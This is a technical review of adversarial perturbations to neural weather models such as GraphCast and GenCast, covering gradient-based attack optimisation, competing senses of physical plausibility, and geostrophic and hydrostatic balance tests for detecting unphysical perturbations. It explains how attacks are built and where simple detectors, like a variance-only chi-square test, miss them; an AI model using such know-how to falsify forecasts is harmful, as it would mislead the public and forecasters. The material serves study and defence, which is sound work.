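# Physical plausibility and spatial scale of adversarial perturbations to learned weather models

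## Adversarial perturbations to weather models and what plausible can mean

An adversarial perturbation to a weather model is a small change to a forecast's starting state, optimised to make the forecast wrong in a chosen way. The technique comes from image recognition, where changes too faint for people to notice can make a neural network misclassify a photograph. It became relevant to meteorology in the early 2020s, when neural networks began to match the accuracy of conventional weather models. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) used it in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* to make GenCast, a Google DeepMind forecasting network, predict extreme wind, heat and rain at places and times where none was coming.

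If the altered starting state resembles real weather, quality control of the incoming data is unlikely to detect the change, and the false forecast may reflect a sensitivity that the atmosphere itself has. If the alteration is a fine-grained pattern that would not occur in the atmosphere, a filter might remove it, and the false forecast is due to a flaw in the network.

So far, adversarial attacks on weather models have been experiments. *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a white paper written for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), reports that nobody has observed such attacks on operational systems. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases of cruder interference with weather data, one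 of them only suspected. Intruders disrupted satellite data at the US weather agency NOAA in 2014, and French authorities more recently investigated possible tampering with temperature sensors at Paris Charles de Gaulle Airport after odd spikes coincided with profitable bets on the weather. Neither case involved an optimised change to a forecast model's input.

### The starting state and how a model uses it

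A physics-based model integrates the equations of motion, thermodynamics and moisture forward in time. A learned weather model is a neural network trained on past atmospheric states to predict the next state. A typical example is GraphCast (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), which covers the globe with a 0.25° latitude-longitude grid of 721 by 1,440 points, about 28 km apart at the equator. At each point, the state holds five surface variables (temperature at 2 m, two components of the wind at 10 m, sea-level pressure and precipitation) and six atmospheric variables on each of 37 pressure levels (temperature, the two horizontal wind components, vertical wind speed, specific humidity and geopotential). A pressure level is a surface of constant pressure, used in place of a fixed altitude. Its geopotential is in effect its height multiplied by gravity, so a low-pressure system appears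 as a dip in the surface. Each point therefore has 227 numbers, and each state has about 235 million. The network takes the current state and the one six hours earlier as input and predicts the state six hours ahead.

In the real atmosphere, many of these numbers depend on one another. The thickness of the air between two pressure levels follows from its temperature (hydrostatic balance), and away from the equator the wind largely follows from the slope of the pressure surfaces (geostrophic balance). The input format enforces neither relation. Temperature at 500 hPa and the height of the 500 hPa surface enter GraphCast as separate numbers, each scaled to zero mean and unit variance, and the network will compute a forecast from any combination of them. A perturbation can therefore move the input far from anything in the training data while keeping each number within its usual range.

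The model produces a forecast by taking its own output as its next input, so a ten-day GraphCast forecast takes 40 steps. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model with 13 pressure levels and 12-hour steps. It starts each step from random noise and refines it into a possible next state, given the previous two states, so repeated runs yield an ensemble of different forecasts. In both models the perturbation enters only once, at the start, so any part of it that the first step damps out is missing from the rest of the forecast.

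The starting state is an analysis, the best available estimate of the atmosphere's present condition. Instruments supply only a fraction of it: according to the Met Office's *Data assimilation methods* page, an operational forecast model has about a billion variables but assimilates only some ten million observations, or one for every hundred unknowns. Forecasting centres fill the gap with a short forecast from the previous analysis, known as the background. ECMWF (2020) describes data assimilation as slightly adjusting that forecast, "in a physically consistent manner", until it closely matches the latest observations, allowing for the uncertainty of both. Most global centres use four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var). *4D-Var for numerical weather prediction* (Bonavita and Lean, 2021) describes this method as estimating the model trajectory most consistent with the background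 and with all observations in a window of typically 6 to 12 hours.

An assimilation system uses each observation to correct nearby grid points and other variables as well as the value observed. It does this with a matrix of background error covariances, which describes how forecast errors in different places and variables are correlated. For example, a low pressure reading from a buoy also changes the nearby winds in the analysis. As a result, analyses are smooth and close to balance. GraphCast and GenCast were trained on ERA5, ECMWF's long archive of analyses, using the years 1979 to 2017 and 1979 to 2018 respectively. Both networks therefore learned from states that an assimilation system produced, and their response to any other kind of state is extrapolation.

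### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let x be the analysis, δ the perturbation, F the model run forward to the target time, and y* the false weather that the attacker wants. The attack is then the problem

minimise over δ: ‖F(x + δ) − y*‖², subject to s(δ) ≤ ε

where s is some measure of the size of the perturbation and ε is the limit on it. Published attacks vary the parts. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, use the squared distance to a complete target state. Imgrund and colleagues replace the distance with a score computed from the forecast, for example the lowest wind speed predicted anywhere around London, which the attacker tries to raise. Their s is the standard deviation of δ over the globe, taken separately for each variable, and δ must average to zero. The problem as written contains no reference to balance, scale or weather. Among all perturbations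 inside the limit, its solution is the most effective one, whatever that happens to look like.

An attacker can solve this problem with gradients. A neural network is a chain of differentiable operations, so a computer can calculate how a slight change in any input value would affect the distance to y*. It runs the forecast from x, measures the distance, and carries derivatives backwards through every forecast step. One backward pass gives a derivative for each input value, about 470 million of them for GraphCast's two input states, whereas finding them by trial would take a separate forecast for every value. The attacker then shifts each value slightly in the direction that reduces the distance. If δ now exceeds the limit, a projection step brings it back. Imgrund and colleagues do this by subtracting its mean and shrinking it until its standard deviation equals ε. They repeat the cycle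 50 times, and Arif and colleagues repeat it up to 1,000 times. Training a network uses the same method, but adjusts the weights and keeps the data fixed.

Mahendran and colleagues consider the same attack on a physics-based model too demanding to be feasible. This seems too strong, because meteorologists in the 1990s already had adjoint models, which carry derivatives backwards through a physics-based model. They used them to find the initial changes that most reduced the error of a 48-hour forecast. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) reviews this work. Such derivatives take more work to obtain than a neural network's, but forecasting centres have obtained them for decades.

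### Five senses of plausible

Papers on these attacks describe their perturbations as realistic, plausible, stealthy or indistinguishable from noise, but these words refer to quite different requirements. We can separate five such requirements, ordered from weak to strong.

The weakest requirement is that every value in x + δ lie within the observed range, and optimisation can violate even this. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that gradient descent on a starting state occasionally produced slightly negative specific humidity, which is physically impossible. Clipping these values to zero had a negligible effect on the results. Meeting the requirement is also only weak evidence that a perturbation is plausible. If a perturbation warmed all of central Europe by 5 K on an April morning, every value may still lie within the observed range, yet measurements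 from hundreds of stations, balloons and aircraft would contradict it.

A stricter requirement is that δ be no larger than the uncertainty of the analysis, which weather centres estimate. ERA5, for example, comes with an ensemble of data assimilations, and Price and colleagues start GenCast's ensemble forecasts from perturbations derived from it. This requirement rules out the 5 K warming but allows a global checkerboard that alternates between +0.1 K and −0.1 K at neighbouring grid points. Its amplitude is well within the error of an analysis, but no weather alternates perfectly in sign every 28 km.

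What the checkerboard lacks is natural autocorrelation, the resemblance between neighbouring places and between successive times. Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, make its preservation an explicit condition on an attack. Their spatial measure is Moran's I,

I = (N / W) · Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (zᵢ − z̄)(zⱼ − z̄) / Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)²

in which zᵢ is the value at grid point i, z̄ the mean over all N points, wᵢⱼ a weight equal to one over the distance between points i and j, and W the sum of the weights. The index is positive where nearby points tend to depart from the mean in the same direction, near zero for random scatter and negative for a checkerboard. Deng and colleagues compute it for the original and the perturbed input at each time and average the absolute difference. For time they do the same with the correlation between each location's series and a lagged copy of itself.

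Comparing whole fields in this way can miss a perturbation whose variance is small relative to the field's. Suppose temperature on some level has a global standard deviation of 15 K, and so a variance of 225 K². The checkerboard's variance is 0.01 K², so adding it to the temperature field changes Moran's I by less than about 0.0001. The checkerboard fails the test only if one computes the index for δ alone. For models with two input states, the perturbations to the earlier and later states should also look like one disturbance seen six or twelve hours apart.

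A smooth perturbation can also be unphysical. Suppose a patch of air 1,000 km across is warmed between 850 and 500 hPa, by 1 K at its centre, and every other variable is left alone. This perturbation is small and smooth, and can be made as persistent as one likes. But a layer 1 K warmer should be about 15 m thicker, the pressure surfaces above it should bulge, and the wind should adjust to the bulge. The perturbed state includes none of these changes. In a similar published experiment, Arif and colleagues altered only the 2 m temperature among the 20 variables of FourCastNet, another learned model, and left correlated fields such as surface pressure and 10 m wind unchanged. They define physical realism as bounded values and smooth transitions. Their perturbation is less inconsistent than the warm patch, because a shallow warm layer at the ground hardly affects the heights of the pressure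 surfaces above it.

The fourth requirement is that δ have a natural balance between variables and a natural spectrum, meaning that its variance is spread over long and short wavelengths as it is in the atmosphere. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026), a framework for evaluating the output of learned models, describes an unbalanced forecast that has a deep low but no cyclonic winds around it. The framework's balance scores measure how far a forecast's imbalance exceeds that of reference data, because the real atmosphere also departs somewhat from both relations. A perturbation should likewise be judged against the usual amount of imbalance, since a δ in perfect balance everywhere would also be odd.

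In its strongest sense, plausible means that x + δ is a state the atmosphere could hold or, more narrowly, one that an assimilation system could have produced from the day's observations and their errors. A perturbation can meet the broad version but not the narrow one. For example, it might add a small cyclone to the North Atlantic, with winds that circle the dip in the pressure surfaces, matching temperatures and the spectrum of real weather. Such cyclones are common there, but if the buoys, ships and satellites covering that spot report high pressure and light winds, no assimilation system would have put one there that day.

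If an attacker can falsify observations but cannot change the gridded analysis, only the narrow sense of "plausible" matters. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that their attack alters the grid, whereas a real adversary controls data before assimilation, but they argue that their noise limit is a conservative allowance for what one satellite could contribute. That argument addresses how much influence the attacker has, but not which spatial patterns the attacker could produce. Assimilation weighs false observations against the background and other observations, and spreads their effect over neighbouring places and variables, so a grid-scale pattern may be unreachable at any amplitude. Models that forecast directly from observations would remove this constraint, and Mahendran and colleagues report that ECMWF is actively working on them.

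A perturbation can meet other criteria for plausibility and still be too large. An analysis from another year is balanced, smooth and natural in its spectrum, but it differs too much from today's to replace it. Whether a perturbation is small enough also depends on how one measures size. A cyclone that lowers the pressure by 10 hPa on average within a radius of 500 km covers about 0.15% of the Earth's surface, so its root-mean-square size over the globe is only 0.4 hPa. It would pass a global limit of 0.5 hPa but fail any sensible local limit.

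### Imperceptible, undetected, effective

An imperceptible change is one that a person looking at a map would miss, but it can be less physically plausible than a visible one. The 0.1 K checkerboard doesn't show up on a chart with contours every 2 K, yet it is less plausible than the balanced cyclone, which is easy to see.

Whether a perturbation goes undetected depends on the detector. Imgrund and colleagues describe their perturbations as statistically indistinguishable from natural noise, based on a chi-square test of the variance. Even with the natural noise level assumed constant and exactly known, the probability of detection was about 3% for attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2% for precipitation. The statistic depends only on the size of the values, so randomly shuffling them among the grid points would not change it, and the test does not measure autocorrelation, balance or spectrum.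 In their work on tropical cyclones, Deng and colleagues instead assume a defender who trains an anomaly detector on clean historical observations and estimates how likely a given input is. They also want the false storm track to look realistic, without zigzags. That is a property of the forecast, and an unnatural initial state can still produce a realistic track.

A perturbation's effectiveness is how close it brings the forecast to the attacker's target. Effectiveness depends on both the perturbation and the model, and it has no fixed relation to plausibility. Ordinary analysis errors, for example, are plausible in every sense above but do not steer the forecast toward any target.

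### Real sensitivity or a fault in the model

Small differences in the starting state grow into different weather in the real atmosphere too. An effective perturbation is therefore no proof, on its own, that a model is at fault. Three explanations are in play. Optimisation may find meaningful structure, disturbances that would grow in the real atmosphere as well. It may find noise that works only through a spurious sensitivity, a strong response of the learned model to something that would have little effect in reality. Or δ may be a mixture of the two. They lead to different expectations:

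| Measurement | Meaningful structure | Noise exploiting model faults | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of δ | As in natural analysis errors | Poor | Good in one part, poor in another |
| Main scales of δ | Those of weather systems | Close to the grid spacing | Both |
| Same δ in another learned model | Similar change of forecast | Little change | Weaker change, same direction |
| Same δ in a physics-based model | Grows | Dies away quickly | Part of it grows |
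| Attack after smoothing δ | Survives | Fails | Weakens |

Learned models can respond to meaningful structure. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) reports a search for fast-growing perturbations in Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei. The search starts from random noise, repeatedly applies the forecast model to perturbed states, and finds dynamically meaningful patterns that grow from the beginning of the forecast. This is indirect evidence about attacks. The patterns are selected for growth in general rather than for their effect on a chosen target, and because the search builds them from the model's own forecasts, it is unlikely to return anything the model would damp at once. An attack that follows gradients on the raw grid is not constrained in this way.

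*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026) argues that adversarial attacks exploit artifacts of the model. Ueyama and colleagues adapted the GenCast attack of Imgrund and colleagues to suppress heavy rain. The attack changed temperature and wind most at upper levels, although such rain forms mainly through processes in the lower and middle troposphere. When they applied the same perturbations to GraphCast, rain decreased in cases from India and Brazil, but not sufficiently in one from Japan. The two successes are evidence against a fault peculiar to GenCast, but the models may share a fault, since both come from Google DeepMind, were trained on ERA5 and compute on the same kind of internal mesh. Testing the perturbations in a physics-based model would be more informative. Ueyama and colleagues leave this to future work, noting that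 such models need balanced initial states and that unbalanced perturbations may decay quickly in them.

The best direct evidence at present suggests a mixture, in which the changes partly repair errors in the analysis and partly exploit quirks of the model. Vonich and Hakim use the attack's formula with the truth as y*, optimising the starting state so that the forecast comes closer to the weather that followed. In earlier work with GraphCast, they had cut the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average over 732 starting times. When Pangu-Weather ran from the same optimised states, its average improvement peaked at 21%, on day four. If the changes only repaired errors in the analysis, both models should have improved about equally, and if they only exploited quirks of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather should not have improved at all. The new experiments also allow small corrections to GraphCast itself,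 and they accept a change to the starting state only if it improves Pangu-Weather's forecast too. The gap between the models in mean error reduction fell from 64% to 10%. Some of that agreement follows from the acceptance rule, but the result still shows that changes useful to both models exist and that unrestricted optimisation does not settle on them.

These experiments also showed that learned weather models are strong denoisers, and fine-scale noise in the starting state can vanish during the first forecast step. When it does, it has almost no influence on the quantity being minimised, so the optimiser may leave it in δ even though it doesn't contribute to the result. Showing that grid-scale noise causes an adversarial perturbation's effect therefore requires removing the noise and running the forecast again.

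## Testing a perturbation for geostrophic and hydrostatic balance

A balance test compares the variables of a perturbation δ with one another, for example its wind with the slope of its height field. The test requires only δ and the latitudes and pressure levels of its grid, not a forecast run.

### The equations, applied to the perturbation

In geostrophic balance, the wind on a pressure surface has the components

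u_g = −(1/f) ∂Φ/∂y and v_g = (1/f) ∂Φ/∂x

where u_g is the eastward and v_g the northward component, x and y are distances to the east and north, and Φ is the geopotential, equal to height Z times gravity g. The Coriolis parameter f is 2Ω sin φ, with Ω the Earth's rotation rate (7.29 × 10⁻⁵ radians per second) and φ the latitude. At 45° it is about 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ per second. The geostrophic wind blows along the height contours and is stronger where they lie closer together.

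Both equations are linear. If the analysis and the perturbed state are each in geostrophic balance, the difference between them is too. We can therefore put δΦ, the geopotential part of the perturbation, in place of Φ and obtain the wind that should accompany it. For a height wave of amplitude A and wavelength L, that wind has an amplitude of 2πgA/(fL). At 45° latitude this gives:

| Wavelength | Wind that balances a 10 m height wave | Height wave that balances a 1 m/s wind | Wind change between 1000 and 500 hPa that balances a 1 K temperature wave |
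|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 km | 1.2 m/s | 8.4 m | 2.4 m/s |
| 1,000 km | 6 m/s | 1.7 m | 12 m/s |
| 200 km | 30 m/s | 0.33 m | 61 m/s |

An attack limited only by the standard deviation of each variable treats a 10 m height wave as equally large at all three wavelengths. The wind needed to balance that wave, however, ranges from a light breeze at 5,000 km to violent-storm strength at 200 km. A perturbation with 10 m height ripples at 200 km and wind changes of 1 m/s is therefore far from geostrophic balance.

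Hydrostatic balance ties heights to temperature through the hypsometric equation,

Z₂ − Z₁ = (R T̄ᵥ / g) ln(p₁/p₂)

in which Z₁ and Z₂ are the heights of a lower surface at pressure p₁ and an upper one at p₂, R is the gas constant of dry air (287 J per kg per K), and T̄ᵥ is the layer's mean virtual temperature. Virtual temperature corrects for the lightness of water vapour: Tᵥ = T(1 + 0.61q), with q the specific humidity in kg per kg. For the layer from 1000 to 500 hPa, the equation gives 20 m of extra thickness for each kelvin of warming. Humidity contributes as well. An extra gram of vapour per kilogram at 280 K counts as 0.17 K of warming, or 3.5 m of thickness in that layer, so a perturbation to humidity alone is also slightly out of balance.

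The hypsometric equation determines the thickness of a layer but not its altitude. The extra 20 m may come from a higher 500 hPa surface, a lower 1000 hPa surface (equivalent to a fall of about 2.4 hPa in surface pressure), or both. A test should therefore compare the thickness between two levels with the temperature between them, without constraining the height of any single level.

Subtracting the geostrophic wind at p₁ from that at p₂, and replacing the thickness by its hypsometric value, gives the thermal wind relation:

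u_g(p₂) − u_g(p₁) = −(R/f) ln(p₁/p₂) ∂T̄ᵥ/∂y

v_g(p₂) − v_g(p₁) = (R/f) ln(p₁/p₂) ∂T̄ᵥ/∂x

The thermal wind relation follows from the two balances and links temperature directly to wind, so it is useful for testing an attack that alters those two variables and leaves the heights alone. Take the patch of air 1,000 km across that was warmed by 1 K between 850 and 500 hPa in the earlier example. If we treat it as half of a wave 2,000 km long, the wind at its edges should change by between 4 and 5 m/s from the bottom of the layer to the top. A perturbation that includes the warming but not this change in wind fails the test.

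### Balance residuals

A balance residual is whatever remains of a perturbation after subtracting the part that the relation explains. Write δu, δv, δΦ and δTᵥ for the wind, geopotential and virtual-temperature parts of δ. The geostrophic residual is a wind with the components

δu + (1/f) ∂δΦ/∂y and δv − (1/f) ∂δΦ/∂x

and the hydrostatic residual of a layer is

(δΦ₂ − δΦ₁) − R δT̄ᵥ ln(p₁/p₂).

Dividing the hydrostatic residual by R ln(p₁/p₂) gives the temperature change, in kelvins, that would remove the mismatch. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues, 2026) instead divides by the layer's thickness and reports a relative error. This works for a full state, where the thickness is never zero. But a perturbation's thickness passes through zero wherever it changes sign, and the relative error is meaningless there.

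Pasquini and colleagues approximate the logarithm by the pressure difference divided by the mean pressure, which causes a smaller error when testing δ than when testing the full state. Between 500 and 400 hPa, the approximation underestimates the expected thickness of the full state by about 0.4%, or nearly 7 m, as much as a temperature error of 1 K would. For a perturbation of 1 K, the same 0.4% is less than 3 cm.

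A further residual uses only the wind. Any horizontal wind field has a rotating part, measured by its vorticity ∂v/∂x − ∂u/∂y, and a spreading part, measured by its divergence ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y. The geostrophic wind has almost no divergence, so in large-scale weather outside the tropics the vorticity is much larger than the divergence. *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) uses the ratio of mean absolute divergence to mean absolute vorticity. If an optimiser filled δu and δv with independent random noise of equal strength, this ratio would be close to one. Where the state includes vertical motion, as GraphCast's does, the continuity equation adds a check: ∂ω/∂p = −(∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y), where ω is the rate at which a parcel's pressure changes as it rises or sinks. When air spreads out in a layer, more must flow in from above or below, so a perturbation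 to the divergence with no matching change in ω fails this check.

The test's result can depend on how slopes are computed. A common method, centered differences, uses the difference between the grid points on either side of a given point. In a checkerboard pattern those two points have equal values, so the computed slope is zero and the method misses the pattern. Differences between adjacent points, or derivatives of spherical harmonics, can detect it.

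The opposite problem is more common, because calculating the slope of the height field amplifies short waves. Consider a perturbation that consists of a 10 m height wave 5,000 km long, the 1.2 m/s wind that balances it, and a 0.5 m height ripple with a wavelength of 120 km and no balancing wind. The ripple alone implies a geostrophic wind of 2.5 m/s, twice the wind in the large wave. The total residual therefore makes the perturbation look badly unbalanced, although 95% of its height amplitude is balanced. It is better to compute the residual separately for different ranges of wavelength, or to recompute it after smoothing, as Pasquini and colleagues did with forecasts.

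### What to compare a residual with

A residual should match the natural amount of imbalance rather than be zero, because air that accelerates or follows a curved path cannot be exactly geostrophic. Bonavita points out that in midlatitude weather systems the ageostrophic wind, the part left after subtracting the geostrophic wind, is associated with convergence, rising air and rain. Pasquini and colleagues note that assimilation can also add small deviations from balance when it draws the state towards observations. For this reason *ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of forecasts of extreme weather, calculates each balance diagnostic for both the forecast and ERA5 and scores the difference between them, so a forecast gains nothing from having a smaller residual than ERA5.

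These comparisons use full states, whereas a perturbation is a difference between two states. Two analyses of the same hour agree on most of the strong, very large-scale flow, which is close to balance, so subtracting one from the other mostly removes that flow. The difference that remains is mainly in finer, less certain detail. Differences between analyses are therefore likely to contain proportionally more imbalance than the analyses themselves, and a limit taken from full states would be too strict for δ.

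One can compare the residuals of δ with those of a large set of differences between analyses for the same time, grouped by latitude, level and wavelength. The analyses can come from two forecasting centres or from two members of ERA5's ensemble of data assimilations. If the residual wind in these differences were typically half as strong as the total wind, a δ with the same ratio would pass and one with a ratio of 150% would fail. A δ with a ratio of 2% would also fall outside the range, which might suggest that someone had constructed it from the balance equations.

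### Where the tests stop working

Near the equator, f approaches zero, so the wind computed from a given height slope grows without limit. For the 10 m height wave 1,000 km long, the computed wind is 6 m/s at 45° latitude, 24 m/s at 10° and 48 m/s at 5°. Bonavita excludes everything within 20° of the equator, and Wang and colleagues also exclude an equatorial band. Hydrostatic balance also holds in the tropics, so the thickness test still applies there.

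Friction disrupts geostrophic balance in the boundary layer, near the ground. In *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues (2023) tested balance at 850 hPa, near the usual top of this layer, for Storm Ciarán, which struck north-western Europe in November 2023. Over high terrain, this level is too low. Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025), in *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models*, point out that a large share of ERA5's values at 850 hPa lie below the surface. These values are extrapolated and describe no real air, but perturbing them can still change a network's prediction. The middle troposphere suits the test better. According to *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025), ERA5's wind at 500 hPa over the northern midlatitudes closely matches the geostrophic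 wind.

Tightly curved flow requires a different relation. Air circling a low needs a net inward force to stay on its path, and gradient wind balance includes it:

V²/r + fV = ∂Φ/∂r

In a tropical cyclone at 20° latitude, with wind blowing around the centre at V = 40 m/s at a distance of r = 50 km, the curvature term V²/r is 16 times the Coriolis term. For the same height slope, the geostrophic formula would give a wind of about 680 m/s.

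Because this equation contains V², whether a perturbation satisfies it depends on the background state. For a small change δV to a background wind V, the relation is (f + 2V/r) δV = ∂δΦ/∂r. In the cyclone just described, the factor f + 2V/r is 33 times f, so a given change in the height slope balances a wind change one thirty-third as large as the geostrophic formula implies. Testing an attack on a hurricane forecast with the geostrophic residual will therefore show a large imbalance around the storm, even if the perturbation is natural.

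Geostrophic balance also weakens at small scales. The Rossby number is the ratio of air's acceleration along its path to the Coriolis acceleration. It is roughly U/(fL), where U is the wind speed, f is the Coriolis parameter, and L is the distance over which the wind varies. For a 10 m/s wind, it is about 0.1 over 1,000 km and about 1 over 100 km. Pasquini and colleagues computed geostrophic residuals only where the Rossby number was below 0.1.

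Hydrostatic balance holds at much smaller scales than geostrophic balance, but strong updraughts disturb it. In the windstorm Poly, which hit the Netherlands in July 2023, Pasquini and colleagues found deviations near the fronts and in filaments that curled with the winds around the storm. They warn against treating such imbalances as unphysical, since these drive the atmosphere's adjustment. A 28 km grid does not resolve much of this imbalance, because thunderstorms are smaller than a grid cell.

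The test is also limited by the number of levels, because the hypsometric equation needs the mean temperature of a layer and the state contains temperatures only at its top and bottom. GenCast and Pangu-Weather have 13 levels, with none between 850 and 700 hPa. Suppose two analyses are identical except that one is 3 K warmer between 800 and 750 hPa, as it might be if an inversion sat at a slightly different height. Its layer from 850 to 700 hPa is then almost 6 m thicker, but the temperatures at the layer's top and bottom are unchanged. The test then gives a mismatch of 1 K between the two, although both are hydrostatic. Pasquini and colleagues, working with 12 levels, suspected that a simplified layer temperature explained part of the positive deviation they found in both forecasts and analyses. Judging the perturbed state against analyses on the same levels largely allows for this error,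 because those analyses contain it too.

### What happens to an unbalanced perturbation

Suppose δ lowers the height field in one region and changes nothing else. A pressure gradient now acts on air at rest there, with no Coriolis force to oppose it, so the air accelerates towards the low. The low fills as the air converges, and the Coriolis force turns the moving air to the right in the Northern Hemisphere until it blows around the low instead of into it. Gravity waves, similar to ripples on a pond, carry away the surplus energy. This process, called geostrophic adjustment, takes some hours.

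How much of the perturbation remains depends on its wavelength. The simplest model is a single layer of fluid on a rotating plane. Gravity waves in it carry no potential vorticity, which for small disturbances is the vorticity minus f times the relative change in the layer's depth. The final balanced state must therefore have the potential vorticity that was there at the start, and this determines it. A height wave that begins without wind keeps the fraction

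1 / (1 + (2πL_R/L)²)

of its amplitude, where L_R = c/f is the Rossby radius of deformation and c the speed of the gravity waves. A speed of 30 m/s is reasonable for a disturbance that reverses sign between the lower and upper troposphere, and at 45° latitude it gives a radius of about 290 km. The height wave then keeps 88% of its amplitude at a wavelength of 5,000 km, 23% at 1,000 km and 1% at 200 km.

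A rotating wind that begins without any height change shows the opposite pattern, keeping 12% of its strength at a wavelength of 5,000 km, 77% at 1,000 km and 99% at 200 km. At short wavelengths the heights adjust to the wind, and they adjust only slightly, because a height change of just 33 cm balances a 1 m/s wind wave 200 km long.

In a physics-based model, small-scale height noise should disperse within hours, whereas the rotating part of small-scale wind noise survives geostrophic adjustment and lasts until mixing and shear remove it. The geostrophic residual doesn't distinguish the two, because noise in the heights alone and noise in the wind alone both have a residual as large as the perturbation itself. Yet a height change of only a few centimetres or decimetres would balance the wind noise, so it helps to express the residual in metres of height as well as in metres per second.

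### Adjustment in learned models

A learned model has no equation that forces it to adjust toward balance, and it trained on states that were already close to balance. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, examined how Pangu-Weather responds to an unbalanced state. They started from the average winter state and subtracted the model's own drift from it at every step, so that nothing would change without a perturbation. They then lowered the 500 hPa surface over the western North Pacific by 100 m, tapering the change to zero at 2,000 km from the centre, and left every other variable and level unchanged.

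The perturbation severely violates both balances. It lowers the 500 hPa surface by 100 m without changing the wind, which violates geostrophic balance. It also violates hydrostatic balance. With the neighbouring surfaces fixed, the layer from 600 to 500 hPa becomes 100 m thinner and the layer above it 100 m thicker. By the hypsometric equation, the lower layer would have to cool by 19 K and the upper layer warm by 15 K, but the perturbation leaves temperatures unchanged.

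Pangu-Weather responded much as theory predicts. After one hour the wind had reached about 5 m/s and was blowing into the low. That speed is plausible, since a 100 m dip over roughly 1,000 km accelerates air by 3.5 m/s in an hour, and by more where the slope is steepest. After three hours the wind was about 10 m/s and had turned clockwise everywhere, and after six it was nearly parallel to the height contours. The low's depth fell from 100 m to 89, 74 and 58 m at those three times. When Hakim and Masanam moved the disturbance to the equator, the wind turned more slowly and in opposite directions on either side, and signals spread east and west along the equator at about 20 m/s, a typical speed for tropical gravity waves.

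This is good evidence that a learned model can respond to an unbalanced perturbation in a physically plausible way, but it comes from one model and one kind of perturbation. The disturbance was broad and smooth, so the experiment does not show how Pangu-Weather responds to grid-scale noise. The experiment also did not include a parallel run of a physics-based model, which Hakim and Masanam consider difficult because unbalanced starting states produce rapid oscillations that are hard to resolve.

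*Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (2024) reports a less favourable result from a similar comparison in another setting, where a local perturbation was made in three models. In UFS, a physics-based model from the United States, a gravity wave spread out from the perturbation. SFNO, a learned model descended from FourCastNet, produced only a weak wave, and GraphCast produced none. Apart from the wave, the three responses had similar horizontal patterns near the perturbation, but those in the learned models were much stronger and extended over a greater depth. When the learned models then assimilated surface pressure observations over repeated cycles, their states drifted away from reality even though they fitted those observations well. The study attributes the drift to noisy corrections and to models that "seem to have no way to restore balance".

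The two results are compatible. Pangu-Weather has a version with a one-hour step, which can follow the adjustment. GraphCast uses a six-hour step, and in that time the fastest gravity waves, at about 300 m/s, travel 6,500 km, so its training data contain few traces of how they spread. A component of an adversarial perturbation that the atmosphere would shed within hours may therefore remain in a learned forecast, and at a greater strength. That would be a spurious sensitivity in the sense used here, which an optimiser could exploit.

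### Balance in the forecasts of learned models

Most research on balance in learned models examines their forecasts rather than perturbations to their input. It is indirectly relevant to attacks because whether a model has learned the relation between wind and height may affect whether it responds to the two together or separately.

Bonavita compared Pangu-Weather with ERA5 and with ECMWF's physics-based model, averaging over three days in September 2023. The ratio of ageostrophic to geostrophic wind stayed close to ERA5's at all lead times in the physics-based model, but in Pangu-Weather it was lower and fell further with lead time. Pangu-Weather's ratio of divergence to vorticity also fell, and the vertical motion derived from its winds was about 40% weaker than in physics-based forecasts of the same nominal resolution. Bonavita concludes that the model's wind and height fields become dynamically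 inconsistent, but a lower ratio of ageostrophic to geostrophic wind means that the wind is closer to geostrophic balance. The forecasts have less than the natural amount of imbalance, the part connected with rising air and rain, which fits the general tendency of such models to blur their forecasts.

Later studies found too much imbalance instead, and traced much of it to fine-scale noise. Charlton-Perez and colleagues computed geostrophic winds for Storm Ciarán from the height fields of four learned models, and several were visibly noisy. Smoothing all fields to about 1° resolution removed the noise, and the difference between the actual and gradient winds then had a similar pattern and size in learned and physics-based models. They could not conclude that the learned models' weak winds came from a failure of balance. *FastNet* (2025) reports honeycomb patterns in the geostrophic wind of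 another learned model, which became smoother when training also penalised errors in horizontal gradients.

Pasquini and colleagues found the same thing at higher resolution in Bris, a Norwegian learned model with a 2.5 km grid over northern Europe. In its forecasts of Poly, ageostrophic winds at 500 hPa were stronger than in the analyses or in a physics-based model on the same grid, and they grew with lead time. Averaging over windows of 13 by 13 grid points, about 32 km across, brought them close to the values in the other two datasets. Average hydrostatic deviations were similar in all three datasets without any smoothing. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) describes a comparable contrast in Pangu-Weather's forecast of Typhoon Khanun, which preserved the relation between height and temperature but not, to the same degree,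 the relation between height and wind. A likely reason is that the hydrostatic test uses a single column of air and no horizontal gradients, so it does not amplify noise. An adversarial perturbation could therefore pass the hydrostatic test and fail the geostrophic one.

The same forecast can also have too little imbalance at one time and too much at another. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (2026) follows a two-year run of the learned model FuXi. On day 11, the thickness of the layer between 500 and 400 hPa stopped matching the layer's temperature, by the standard of ERA5. At about the same time, the ageostrophic wind at 500 hPa fell to half its strength in ERA5, but it stayed within ERA5's daily range until day 45 north of the equator and day 60 south of it. Restoring hydrostatic balance at each step did not prevent the run from failing.

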